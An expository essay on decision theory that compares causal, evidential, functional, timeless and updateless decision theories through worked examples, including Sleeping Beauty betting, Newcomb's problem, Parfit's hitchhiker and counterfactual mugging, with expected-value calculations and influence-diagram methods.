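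In game theory, an information set is a set of decision points that a player can't tell apart. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), CDT assumes that departing from one's strategy at one point in such a set causes no change at the others. The assumption is correct as a claim about causes, but in the best-of-three problem it means that the agent never evaluates the only two outcomes that can occur.

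The problem depends on the agent being deterministic. In a discussion below the essay, a reader argued that CDT can approve of the best policy if the instances can randomise freely. Suppose each of the other two presses independently with probability P. Exactly one of them presses with probability 2P(1 − P), so pressing changes the agent's expected payoff by

$1,000 × 2P(1 − P) − $1.

This expression is positive for any P between about 0.05% and 99.95%. The best policy for all three to share is to press with a probability of about 99.95%, where the expression is exactly zero. A CDT agent who expects the others to follow this policy is therefore indifferent and may follow it too. But if she expects the others never to press, she strictly prefers not to press, so never pressing is more stable.

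In a variant, pressing costs nothing unless exactly one instance presses, in which case the agent loses $1. Deterministic instances can never incur this penalty. A CDT agent who gives any probability to the others not pressing still finds pressing slightly worse, because she imagines being the only one to press. FDT agents also imagine impossible things, as the essay concedes, but they don't give up $1,000 to avoid an impossible penalty.

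### Double counting in Sleeping Beauty

In the best-of-three problem there are always three instances. New difficulties arise when an agent doesn't know how many there are. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, since she knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3, since if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads.

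Suppose that at each waking she chooses Left, which pays $5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays $2 if it landed tails. On Sunday, a plan of always choosing Left is worth 1/2 × $5 = $2.50, and a plan of always choosing Right is worth 1/2 × 2 × $2 = $2. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) uses these payoffs to show that a thirder who follows EDT picks Right, the worse plan. When she wakes, she values Left at 1/3 × $5, or about $1.67. She gives tails a probability of 2/3, and if the coin landed tails, choosing Right now means that she also chooses it at the other waking, so she values Right at 2/3 × 2 × $2, or about $2.67.

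She has counted the second waking twice. It first doubles her odds on tails, from 1 to 1 up to 2 to 1. It then doubles what a choice is worth if the coin landed tails, because she takes credit for two bets. The result is that she bets on tails at odds of 4 to 1, although the best plan from Sunday's point of view is to bet at no more than 2 to 1. The four combinations are:

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
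| CDT: credit for one bet | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| EDT: credit for both bets | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

An FDT agent sets an output that both wakings share, so she too counts the results of both as effects of her decision. *Operationalizing FDT* concludes that, by default, FDT has the same problem as EDT.

A bookmaker can turn the 4 to 1 odds into a certain loss for Beauty. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a set of bets adapted from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. In one version, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 on average. At each waking, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT counts the $6 from both tails wakings, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × −$19 + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67. She accepts every bet and loses $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19)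 or tails ($12 − $14).

Halfers who follow CDT are vulnerable to the opposite mistake, because they never count the second waking. Christopher Hitchcock devised a set of bets that exploits them. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position by rejecting CDT for this problem, arguing that Beauty's choice today also decides what she does at the other waking.

Double counting can occur even when the number of people is fixed. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true. The agent had given the statement a probability of 0.5, so she should now be willing to bet at 99%. But suppose the universe is large enough to contain many copies of her, each with its own calculator, and she cares about their total winnings.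 She has already raised her odds to 99 to 1, but she also reasons that 99 times as many copies see this report if the statement is true as if it is false, and that all of them will bet as she does. She therefore bets at odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, a probability of 99.99%.

### Repairs and their costs

Beauty could keep the thirder's probabilities and follow CDT. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs CDT with a generalised form of thirding and EDT with a generalised form of halving. The two pairings agree in every game in which a player never meets the same information set twice. But a CDT agent still defects against her twin and doesn't press the green button, so *Operationalizing FDT* looks for another approach.

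An EDT agent could become a halfer who rules out only possibilities in which nobody has her present experience. This works for the simple version of Sleeping Beauty, but *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a game in which it fails. The coin lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. On heads Beauty wakes once, in room 1. On tails she wakes once, in room 2. On edge she wakes once in each room, with her memory erased in between. At each waking, Left pays $3 on heads or tails, and Right pays $2 on edge. Always choosing Left has an expected payoff of 2/3 × $3 = $2, and always choosing Right has an expected payoff of 1/3 × 2 × $2, or about $1.33.

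In room 1, a halfer rules out tails and gives heads and edge a probability of 1/2 each. The rooms are symmetrical, so she expects to make the same choice in room 2. She values Left at 1/2 × $3 = $1.50 and Right at 1/2 × 2 × $2 = $2, and chooses Right. By ruling out tails, she ignores the $3 that the same reasoning would have won her in room 2. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) presents a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which EDT agents face a guaranteed loss, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that a choice in one situation is evidence about the choice in another that is symmetrical but not identical.

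*Operationalizing FDT* proposes a more drastic repair, a form of updatelessness in which the agent never changes a probability because of an observation. In the game with two rooms, Beauty would keep tails at 1/3 and choose Left. In ordinary life she would still bet sensibly, because a choice she makes on seeing rain has effects only where she sees rain. Yudkowsky and Soares's smoker already reasons similarly, since she multiplies the value of smoking by p without first raising p to reflect that S is the procedure doing the calculation.

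The drawback is an awkward boundary between thinking and looking. An agent has to learn from logical arguments, or she could never work anything out. She is therefore allowed to change her probability for the product of two numbers after multiplying them in her head, but not after reading the answer off a calculator. The essay calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly but offers no better one.

Armstrong (2011) addresses what Beauty should do and sets aside what she should believe. A few principles settle what she should do once the decision is fully specified, including whose winnings she cares about. For agents who are not identical, his theory relies on "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how one agent's decision is connected with another's. Armstrong recommends the theory for the gains it allows, without claiming that it is the ideal decision theory. It doesn't tell Beauty how probable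 heads is, which many people want to know even when they have nothing to bet on.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers that question and rejects the repairs. Double counting affects only agents who take credit for other instances' choices and care about those instances' winnings. If Beauty stopped being a thirder for this reason, her opinion about a coin would depend on her decision theory and on how selfish she was. An agent unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT would have to adjust her beliefs accordingly. The essay argues that Beauty should keep her probabilities and commit on Sunday to refusing the waking bet, if she can. If she can't, she should accept that bet when she wakes, because by then she has good reason to think the coin landed tails. She can foresee on Sunday that accepting both Sunday's bet and the waking bets will leave her $2 poorer overall. Turning down Sunday's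 bet wouldn't help, because she would still accept the waking bets and would lose $3.50 on average instead of $2.

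## Setting the node and calculating expected utility

Sleeping Beauty's difficulties come from the probabilities she uses to choose. Once an agent has settled on her probabilities and drawn her network, calculating expected utility takes only arithmetic.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a)).

The symbols have these meanings:

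- *a* is an action open to the agent, and argmaxₐ picks the action that makes the expression after it largest.
- *P* is her probability distribution over all the nodes, including the computation nodes.
- *G* is her logical-causal graph, whose arrows show logical as well as physical dependence.
- *x* is what she has observed. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem she has seen nothing relevant, so x drops out.
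- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value.
- FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is the decision-procedure node. The underlining marks a label.
- FDT(P, G, x), without underlining, is the action she ends up choosing.

The CDT formula replaces the intervention on the decision-procedure node with do(Act = a), and the EDT formula replaces it with conditioning on Act = a. Both also condition on x, whereas in FDT x only determines which node the agent sets.

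Yudkowsky and Soares think that, strictly speaking, FDT needs an operator that takes any logical sentence and revises P to describe a world where that sentence is true. They don't know how to define one, so they give the agent a graph that already shows what depends on what, and they reuse Pearl's do operator.

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) gives a second formal treatment. In it, EDT, CDT and TDT agents all choose the act a that maximises the sum of P(o | a) × U(o | a) over every outcome o, where an outcome is a complete state of the network. They differ only in what they do to the network beforehand. An EDT agent leaves it unchanged, and a CDT agent cuts the arrows into its act. A TDT agent adds the decision-procedure node and cuts any arrows into that node instead.

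MacDermott and colleagues write FDT's expected utility as E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], where D̃ is the agent's decision rule, which gives an act for each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing before she chooses, so her rule is either "one box" or "two boxes", and all three versions give the same result.

### Reducing the network to one number per option

Yudkowsky and Soares give the predictor's mistakes a node of their own, Accuracy, which is "right" with probability 0.99 and "wrong" with probability 0.01. Suppose the predictor also writes her prediction in a notebook that nobody will read. The arrows are then

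Output → Act → Payoff

Output → Prediction → Closed box → Payoff

Accuracy → Prediction → Notebook

To evaluate an option, the agent can reduce this network in four steps.

1. She cuts any arrows into Output and sets it, say to "one box". Here there are no arrows to cut, but the intervention still removes one factor from the joint probability, namely her prior probability for her own output.
2. She deletes nodes that can't affect the payoff. The notebook has no arrows out of it, and the probabilities of its possible contents add up to 1, so leaving it out changes nothing. Deleting one node may leave another with no arrows out of it, so she repeats the step until none remain.
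3. She merges nodes that follow from their parents with certainty. The act is the same as the output. The prediction matches the output if Accuracy is "right" and is the opposite if it is "wrong". The closed box is full exactly when the prediction is "one box". Substituting each rule into the next makes the payoff a function of Output and Accuracy alone.
4. She averages over whatever is still uncertain, which here is only Accuracy.

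After the third step, she has this table:

| | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Output "one box" | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Output "two boxes" | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The fourth step gives

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

and she takes one box.

In the usual table for Newcomb's problem, the columns are "box full" and "box empty", and taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each. If the columns are instead "predictor accurate" and "predictor inaccurate", neither option is better in both, so the dominance argument doesn't apply. Comparing options column by column makes sense only if the agent's choice doesn't change the column. A CDT agent thinks her choice doesn't change the contents of the box, while an FDT agent thinks the contents vary with her output but the predictor's accuracy doesn't.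 Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every method of evaluating options has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't settle which method is right. They compare imagining a different act while holding the procedure's output fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048.

### The older method for influence diagrams

Decision analysts have long simplified networks in a similar way. An influence diagram is a network that also has decision nodes, whose values the agent chooses, and value nodes, which represent utility. Analysts used to convert such a diagram into a decision tree, with a separate path for every possible course of events. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 1986) introduced an algorithm that works on the diagram directly.

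Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* explains the operations for solving an influence diagram. The analyst deletes "barren" nodes, which have no outgoing arrows, and substitutes the rule of a deterministic node into its children. If an uncertain node's only outgoing arrow goes to utility, the analyst averages over it. Once utility depends only on a decision and on things the agent will know when she makes it, the analyst picks the best value for that decision. These operations all carry over to a network with a decision-procedure node.

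Shachter's algorithm also reverses arrows, which Newcomb's problem doesn't require. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, gives a medical example in which a disease causes an internal condition, and the condition causes a symptom. The physician sees only the symptom before deciding on treatment. Of all patients, 21.5% have the condition. The symptom appears in 70% of patients with the condition and 20% of those without it. The arrow runs from condition to symptom, but she needs the probability of the condition given the symptom. To reverse the arrow, she multiplies the probabilities, adds up the cases with the symptom, and divides:

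0.215 × 0.7 / (0.215 × 0.7 + 0.785 × 0.2) = 0.1505 / 0.3075 ≈ 0.49.

Reversing an arrow from one node to another applies Bayes's theorem. Each node also inherits the other's parents, so a reversal can add arrows to the network. The arrow can't be reversed if a second path of arrows leads from the first node to the second, because the reversal would create a cycle.

An agent who has observed nothing can avoid reversing arrows by starting at the payoff end. Once she has deleted the barren nodes, at least one remaining node points only to the payoff, so she can average over it and move on to the next. If she has observed something that doesn't depend on her output, she can use the method in *Evidence Absorption and Propagation through Evidence Reversals* (Shachter, 2013). She puts the observed value into the rules of the observed node's children, deletes the arrows to them, and reverses the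 arrows into the observed node. Observations that depend on her output need different treatment.

The two kinds of diagram also treat decision nodes differently. MacDermott and colleagues point out that influence diagrams don't specify the probabilities of decisions, whereas the networks in this debate do, and the theories disagree about how to use them. A decision node in an influence diagram also stands for a single act at a particular time. Shachter assumes that whoever makes a later decision remembers the earlier ones, but Andy at eight o'clock doesn't know what his copy chose. If the output of Andy's procedure is the only decision node, both acts become ordinary nodes that follow from it, so there is no earlier decision to remember.

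*A method for using belief networks as influence diagrams* (2022) builds on Shachter's work to solve decision problems with algorithms designed for ordinary probability questions. This is especially easy when the decision-procedure node has no parents, because setting such a node gives the same probabilities as observing it. The agent can then use an ordinary probability program to calculate the expected payoff given each output.

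### How good the predictor has to be

Let α be the probability that the closed box is full if the agent's procedure outputs "one box", and β the probability that it is full if the procedure outputs "two boxes". Then

EU(one box) = α × $1,000,000

EU(two boxes) = β × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and one box is better exactly when α − β is greater than 0.001. The threshold is the $1,000 in the open box divided by the $1,000,000 that may be in the closed one. With only $10,000 at stake in the closed box, it would be 0.1.

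If the predictor is right with probability q about either output, α is q and β is 1 − q. The condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0.001, so q must be above 0.5005. At q = 0.5005, both options are worth $500,500.

Now suppose the agent isn't sure that anyone has modelled her. With probability g, the predictor runs her procedure and fills the box if it outputs "one box". Otherwise, the predictor fills the box with a fixed probability r, whatever the agent would do. A gating variable represents this uncertainty, and the agent's output has no effect on it. The probabilities of a full box are

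α = g + (1 − g) × r

β = (1 − g) × r

and their difference is g. One box is therefore better when g is above 0.001, whatever the value of r. If g is 0.01 and r is 0.5, taking one box is worth $505,000 and taking both is worth $496,000. Yudkowsky requires only a "significant" probability that the predictor's computation correlates with Andy's, and puts no number on it.

The thresholds of 0.1% for g and 50.05% for average accuracy are the same condition. A predictor with a gating variable is right about a "one box" output with probability α and about a "two boxes" output with probability 1 − β. The average of these is (1 + g)/2, which is 50.05% when g is 0.1%. If r is 0.5, she is equally accurate about both outputs. If r is 0.9, she is right 90.01% of the time when the output is "one box" and 10.09% of the time when it is "two boxes", which still averages 50.05%.

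A predictor's good overall record therefore does not guarantee that α and β differ. If 99% of players take one box, a predictor who fills the box every time is right 99% of the time. But α and β are both 1, so an agent who knew this should take both boxes. The expected values of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both assume that the predictor is 99% accurate about each kind of player.

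The rate r cancels because the open box always adds exactly $1,000 and each dollar counts equally. If the agent's utility is instead the square root of the money she receives, an extra dollar matters less the more she has, and r affects the result. For taking only the closed box to have higher expected utility, g must be above about 3.2% if the predictor otherwise leaves that box empty (r = 0), but only above about 0.05% if the predictor otherwise fills it (r = 1).

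Payoffs can have the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Altair uses arbitrary payoffs: u₄ for defecting against a cooperator, u₃ for mutual cooperation, u₂ for mutual defection and u₁ for cooperating against a defector, from highest to lowest. His network has one node for the agent's algorithm and another for whatever else the opponent might use. He leaves the answer in terms of conditional probabilities. He notes that the agent should cooperate if the opponent's move nearly always matches hers, and defect if it is independent of hers. If the opponent runs her procedure with probability s and otherwise cooperates with probability c, then

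EU(cooperate) − EU(defect) = s(u₃ − u₂) − (1 − s)[c(u₄ − u₃) + (1 − c)(u₂ − u₁)].

The probability c that a player who doesn't run the agent's procedure will cooperate cancels only if defecting against him gains the same amount whichever move he makes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. If s is the probability that the other player runs her procedure, the agent should cooperate when s is above 1/3 if c is 0, but only when s is above 1/2 if c is 1.

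### When the three theories agree

In most everyday decisions, EDT, CDT and FDT give identical figures. Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition that guarantees this: the act causes every correlation between itself and other nodes, except perhaps its correlation with the decision-procedure node. Then

E(V | Act = a) = E(V | do(Act = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = a)).

Suppose someone who hasn't seen a forecast is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and nobody has predicted or copied her decision. Taking the umbrella is no evidence about the weather, so conditioning on the act gives the same expected utility as intervening on it. Her procedure affects only whether she takes the umbrella, so setting its output also gives the same expected utility.

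EDT and FDT can agree when CDT disagrees with both. If the act always matches the output and the output node has no parents, observing the act is equivalent to setting the output, so an EDT agent also calculates $990,000 and $11,000 in Newcomb's problem. The figures differ if something else influences the act, such as a cosmic ray that reverses it or a lesion that determines which procedure the agent runs.

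Agents can also make the same choice for different reasons. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is better by $1,000 under CDT and by p × $1,000 under FDT, where p is the probability of having the lesion, so both agents smoke. Altair gives a medical example in which even an EDT agent sometimes makes the same choice. *Toxoplasma* is a parasite that lives mainly in cats, and some researchers have speculated that it makes infected people fonder of them. Suppose this is true, that adoring cats is worth a small amount s, and that the infection's worst symptoms cost a large amount B. A CDT agent adores cats regardless of the statistics. An EDT agent does so only if

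s/B > P(symptoms | adores cats) − P(symptoms | doesn't).

If s is 1 and B is 100, the EDT agent adores cats as long as people who do so are less than one percentage point more likely to have symptoms. If they are half a point more likely, both agents adore cats, but the CDT agent calculates an advantage of 1 and the EDT agent an advantage of 0.5.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula starts from P and G, and the probabilities in P don't determine the arrows in G. Shachter's example is a vehicle that needs a full tank to complete its mission and has a gauge that shows whether the tank is full. One network has arrows from the tank to the gauge and to the mission. Another reverses the arrow between the tank and the gauge. Both can represent the same probabilities, but in the second network, tampering with the gauge fills the tank. An agent who draws the wrong arrows from her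 decision-procedure node can make the same kind of mistake, even if all her predictions are accurate.

In Altair's sketch, a TDT agent with a very large network would find the nodes that show the result of a calculation, group those that share a calculation, and give each group a common parent. One of these parents would be the agent's own decision procedure. Altair acknowledges that there is no algorithm yet for placing the nodes or choosing their conditional probabilities. The prior probabilities of their values would also have to come from elsewhere, presumably from whatever process built the network.

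MacDermott and colleagues explain how one could estimate the probabilities for EDT and CDT. For EDT, it is enough to observe similar agents facing the same decision and record their actions and outcomes. For CDT, one would run a randomised trial that assigns each agent an action in a way the predictor can't foresee. In Newcomb's problem, the observational records would also give the right probabilities for FDT, but only if the output of the players' decision procedure accounts for the link between their choices and the box's contents, which the records alone can't show.

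Even with a correct graph and correct probabilities, the calculation is impractical for a realistic model. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such a model would need variables for each of the agent's beliefs, and that she couldn't maximise over all her possible actions. A model with n two-valued variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, so Shenoy's four-variable medical example has 16, and a model with 50 variables would have more than a quadrillion. Someone choosing a plan of 30 yes-or-no decisions has over a billion options to compare.

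Working on one part of the network at a time can reduce the arithmetic. For the medical example, Shenoy counts 59 arithmetical operations with a decision tree and 49 with arrow reversal. Such methods work best when no two nodes are connected by more than one path, but computation nodes often create extra paths. For instance, the two calculators' screens are connected both through the factory that built the machines and through the product they are calculating.

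Yudkowsky and Soares study ideal agents because they expect agents with limited computing power to have similar strengths and weaknesses. That is plausible, but FDT adds a difficulty, because an agent that approximates the formula runs a different computation from one that follows it exactly, and two agents that take different shortcuts may no longer share a procedure. This matters less in Newcomb's problem, where a very small chance of a match is enough, than in a prisoner's dilemma where the agent needs a better than even chance.

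## Observations that depend on the decision

An agent who has observed nothing relevant can set her decision-procedure node to each possible output and compare the results. The comparison is harder when she has already observed something that varies with that output. This can't happen in an ordinary causal network, because the effects of an act come after it, so she can't observe them while deciding. But an accurate prediction varies with her procedure's output and exists before she chooses, so she may already know it when she decides.

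### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker who is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 when they arrive. No one can force her to pay then, but the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares treat dying as a loss equivalent to $1,000,000 and ask whether she should pay when she reaches the city.

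In the city, an EDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing and keeps her money. A CDT agent does the same. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there. Before the driver has decided, the two possible outputs have these expected values:

- pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- refuse: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

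An agent who sets the decision-procedure node may still refuse to pay. Suppose that in the city she sets her output to "refuse" and then conditions on everything she knows, including that the driver rescued her. The intervention lowers the probability of a rescue to 1%, but conditioning on the rescue raises it back to 100%. She concludes that if she refuses, the driver made a mistake and she saves $1,000. A theory that recommends paying therefore needs a rule for observations as well as a rule for outputs.

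### Transparent Newcomb

The same difficulty arises when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, a version Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. The small box contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only the large box on seeing both full. She is right 99% of the time. Before choosing, the agent sees that the large box contains the $1,000,000.

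CDT and EDT agents both take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and neither has any doubt left about the contents. An FDT agent uses a graph with two computation nodes, one for what her procedure outputs when she sees the large box full and one for what it outputs when she sees it empty:

Output if full → Prediction → Large box → Payoff

Accuracy → Prediction

Output if full → Act → Payoff

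Output if empty → Act

Large box → Act

The large box is a gating variable because its contents determine what she sees, and therefore which of the two computations controls her act. Only "output if full" has an arrow to the prediction.

She has seen a full box, so she sets "output if full". Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty. If she sets the output to "one box", the predictor is right with probability 0.99, the large box is full, and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and the box is empty. The other computation then controls her act, which earns q × $1,000 on average. The total is

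0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.

If she sets the output to "two boxes", an accurate predictor leaves the large box empty and she again gets q × $1,000 on average. An inaccurate predictor fills it, and she gets $1,001,000. The total is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00". Taking one box is better for every q between 0 and 1, so she leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. In the hypothetical where she takes both, she probably sees an empty box instead.

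The expression that Yudkowsky and Soares print before this calculation also conditions on seeing a full box, but their sums don't. Conditioning would remove every case in which the box is empty, leaving $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, so an agent who followed the printed expression would take both boxes.

If she sees an empty box, she sets the other node. The prediction doesn't depend on it, so taking the small box as well adds $1,000 whenever the large one is empty and changes nothing else. The correct value of q is therefore 1. Her two outputs together form a policy, a rule that gives an act for each possible observation, and there are four to choose from:

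| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that leaving the $1,000 here is equivalent to paying the driver. In both cases, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if they predict that the agent will then give up $1,000. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the framing explains the difference, since cheating a rescuer feels like a betrayal.

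They also argue from the fact that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take one box if they could do so before the prediction. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give an example for the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that obliges her to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor has not yet made her prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, signing raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $690,000. After the prediction, the contract is worthless to her. An EDT agent never signs, because she would take one box anyway.

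But the EDT agent has a different weakness. Everitt and colleagues show that if she can look into the closed box before choosing, she will avoid it, because once she knows the contents she will take both boxes. With the usual figures, looking reduces her expected winnings from $990,000 to $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, since an agent can always ignore information that she doesn't want to use.

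Schwarz holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who take only the large one, which he considers irrational, leave with $1 million. He can accept every number in the table of policies. But those numbers average over cases in which the large box is empty, and he sees no reason for an agent who can see that it is full to care about those cases.

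### Changing the node, recomputing and not updating

An observation only changes which node an FDT agent sets, so in the city she sets the output her procedure gives when she is there. She doesn't raise the probability of a rescue to 1, so she still compares expected values of −$10,990 and −$990,000.

In timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent keeps what she has learned about the rest of the world but recalculates anything downstream of her output. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) applies this to a hitchhiker who owes $100. She knows that she is in the city, but her rescue depended on her output, so she works out that if she had decided not to pay, the driver would have left her in the desert. This reasoning works even if she made no earlier promise to herself and didn't know at the time that the driver was predicting her.

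*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) proposed a more radical approach, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the world as a computer program that contains the agent's program, S. The agent receives an input X, consisting of all her memories and sense data, and has to choose an output Y. She considers every program that the world might be and finds each place where it runs S on X, or runs something that must give the same answer. She then picks the Y with the highest expected utility, weighting the programs as she did before she received X. She can ignore a possible world that never gives S the input X and doesn't otherwise depend on her output, but she doesn't need to set its probability to zero and rescale the rest.

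The three approaches agree about the hitchhiker but disagree about counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced on 19 March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the $100.

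In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is perfect, the two possible outputs have these values:

- pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

A UDT agent therefore pays, and would still pay if the predictor were much less reliable. Suppose that outputting "pay" raises the probability that she predicts payment by d. Paying then gains 0.5 × d × $10,000 on tails and costs 0.5 × $100 on heads, so it is worthwhile if d is more than one percentage point.

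An FDT agent who follows the published formula also pays, because she never raises the probability of heads above 0.5. A TDT agent refuses. The coin is not downstream of her output, so she still takes it to have landed heads, and in that case paying only loses $100. CDT and EDT agents refuse too. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss, so their plans change when they learn the result.

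It may seem that an agent who never updates must ignore evidence, but in most situations she behaves as if she had updated. Suppose that what she does on observing x affects her payoff only in cases where she observes x, and doesn't affect the probability of observing it. The expected utility of a policy f is then

EU(f) = the sum over all x of P(x) × E(U | x, f(x)).

Each observation x has its own term in the sum, and P(x) is a fixed positive number. She therefore maximizes the sum by picking, for each x, the act that does best given x, which is what an updating agent does.

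Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. An agent gives a probability that the next ball is red, sees the ball, and repeats this until the urn is empty. Her score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to answer with the proportion of red balls left, so she says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after drawing a red ball. By comparing policies, she arrives at the same probabilities that Bayes's theorem would give her.

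The sum no longer separates in the problems above. In transparent Newcomb, the probability of seeing a full box depends on what she would do if she saw one. In counterfactual mugging, her payoff if the coin lands tails depends on what she would do if it landed heads.

Dai's 2009 version chooses an output only for the input the agent has received, which can fail when several instances receive different inputs. Suppose one copy of an agent sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and each can press a left or right button. Both win $10 if they press different buttons. The copy that sees 1 has no reason to prefer either button unless it knows what its procedure outputs for 2. If both copies reason the same way and press left, neither wins. An agent that compares whole policies can choose "left on 1, right on 2", so that both copies win.

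Dai revised the theory along these lines in February 2010, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the new version as a formula. For every policy f, the agent first calculates

EU(f) = the sum over all E of M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history of the world and M(f, E) is its probability if her procedure follows f. This step uses no observations. She finds the best policy, f*, and on receiving the input X she does f*(X). Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to set whole policies, but their formula sets single acts for simplicity. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

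### Cutting arrows and forgetting values

*Operationalizing FDT* handles observations as part of the intervention. In an ordinary causal network, Pearl's intervention do(X = x) can be described in two equivalent ways. One is to cut the arrows into X and then condition on X = x, and the other is to also forget the values of everything downstream of X before conditioning. The extra step makes no difference there because nobody has observed those values. In a logical-causal graph the two procedures give different results, because the hitchhiker already knows that the driver rescued her, and the rescue is downstream of her decision.

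Leaving the incoming arrows in place is also possible, which makes four operators:

| | Keep downstream values | Forget downstream values |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1: refuses to pay the driver | Option 2: pays the driver |
| Keep incoming arrows | Option 3, ordinary EDT: refuses to pay the driver | Option 4: pays the driver |

In the essay, a rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. Under options 2 and 4, the agent forgets that she is in the city, compares 999 with 0, and pays. She pays under options 1 and 3 only if she has separately committed to paying.

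Options 2 and 4 differ when the agent knows something that links her output to an outcome that isn't downstream of it. In the essay's example, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't prevent her death in any causal or logical sense. With option 4, she conditions on burning it, infers that she won't die soon, and burns it. With option 2, she cuts the connection and keeps the $10.

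The essay leaves the choice between them open. It also expresses doubt that the case can arise, because it is hard to see how anyone could prove such a statement by logic alone if the two events had no logical connection. In more ordinary versions, a trustworthy predictor reports the connection, but the essay's agent never updates on reports.

An agent who forgets only downstream values decides as TDT does. In counterfactual mugging, she would still know that the coin landed heads and would refuse to pay. The essay's full proposal avoids this by also forbidding her to update on any observation, a rule it needs anyway to prevent double counting in Sleeping Beauty.

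### Decision rules as nodes

MacDermott and colleagues separate the question of observations from the question of what kind of dependence the arrows represent. They use *mechanised causal graphs*, in which every ordinary variable has an extra parent called its mechanism. The mechanism's value is the rule that gives the variable's probabilities for each combination of its other parents. For the agent's decision D, the mechanism is her decision rule, D̃. For the prediction P, the mechanism P̃ is the method by which the predictor makes it. Transparent Newcomb has these arrows:

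D̃ → D → Payoff

D̃ → P̃ → P → Payoff

P → D

The first two lines alone describe the ordinary Newcomb problem, with D̃ replacing the vaguer predisposition node. The arrow from P to D represents the agent seeing the prediction before she chooses.

A prisoner's dilemma between two programs with the same source code shows why the meaning of an intervention on D̃ also matters. Each machine compiles the code into a form it can run. On the physical reading, an intervention changes the compiled code only on the agent's own machine, so her twin's rule stays the same. The graph then has the shared source code as a common cause of both rules. On the logical reading, an intervention changes how the code compiles on every machine, so the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to her twin's.

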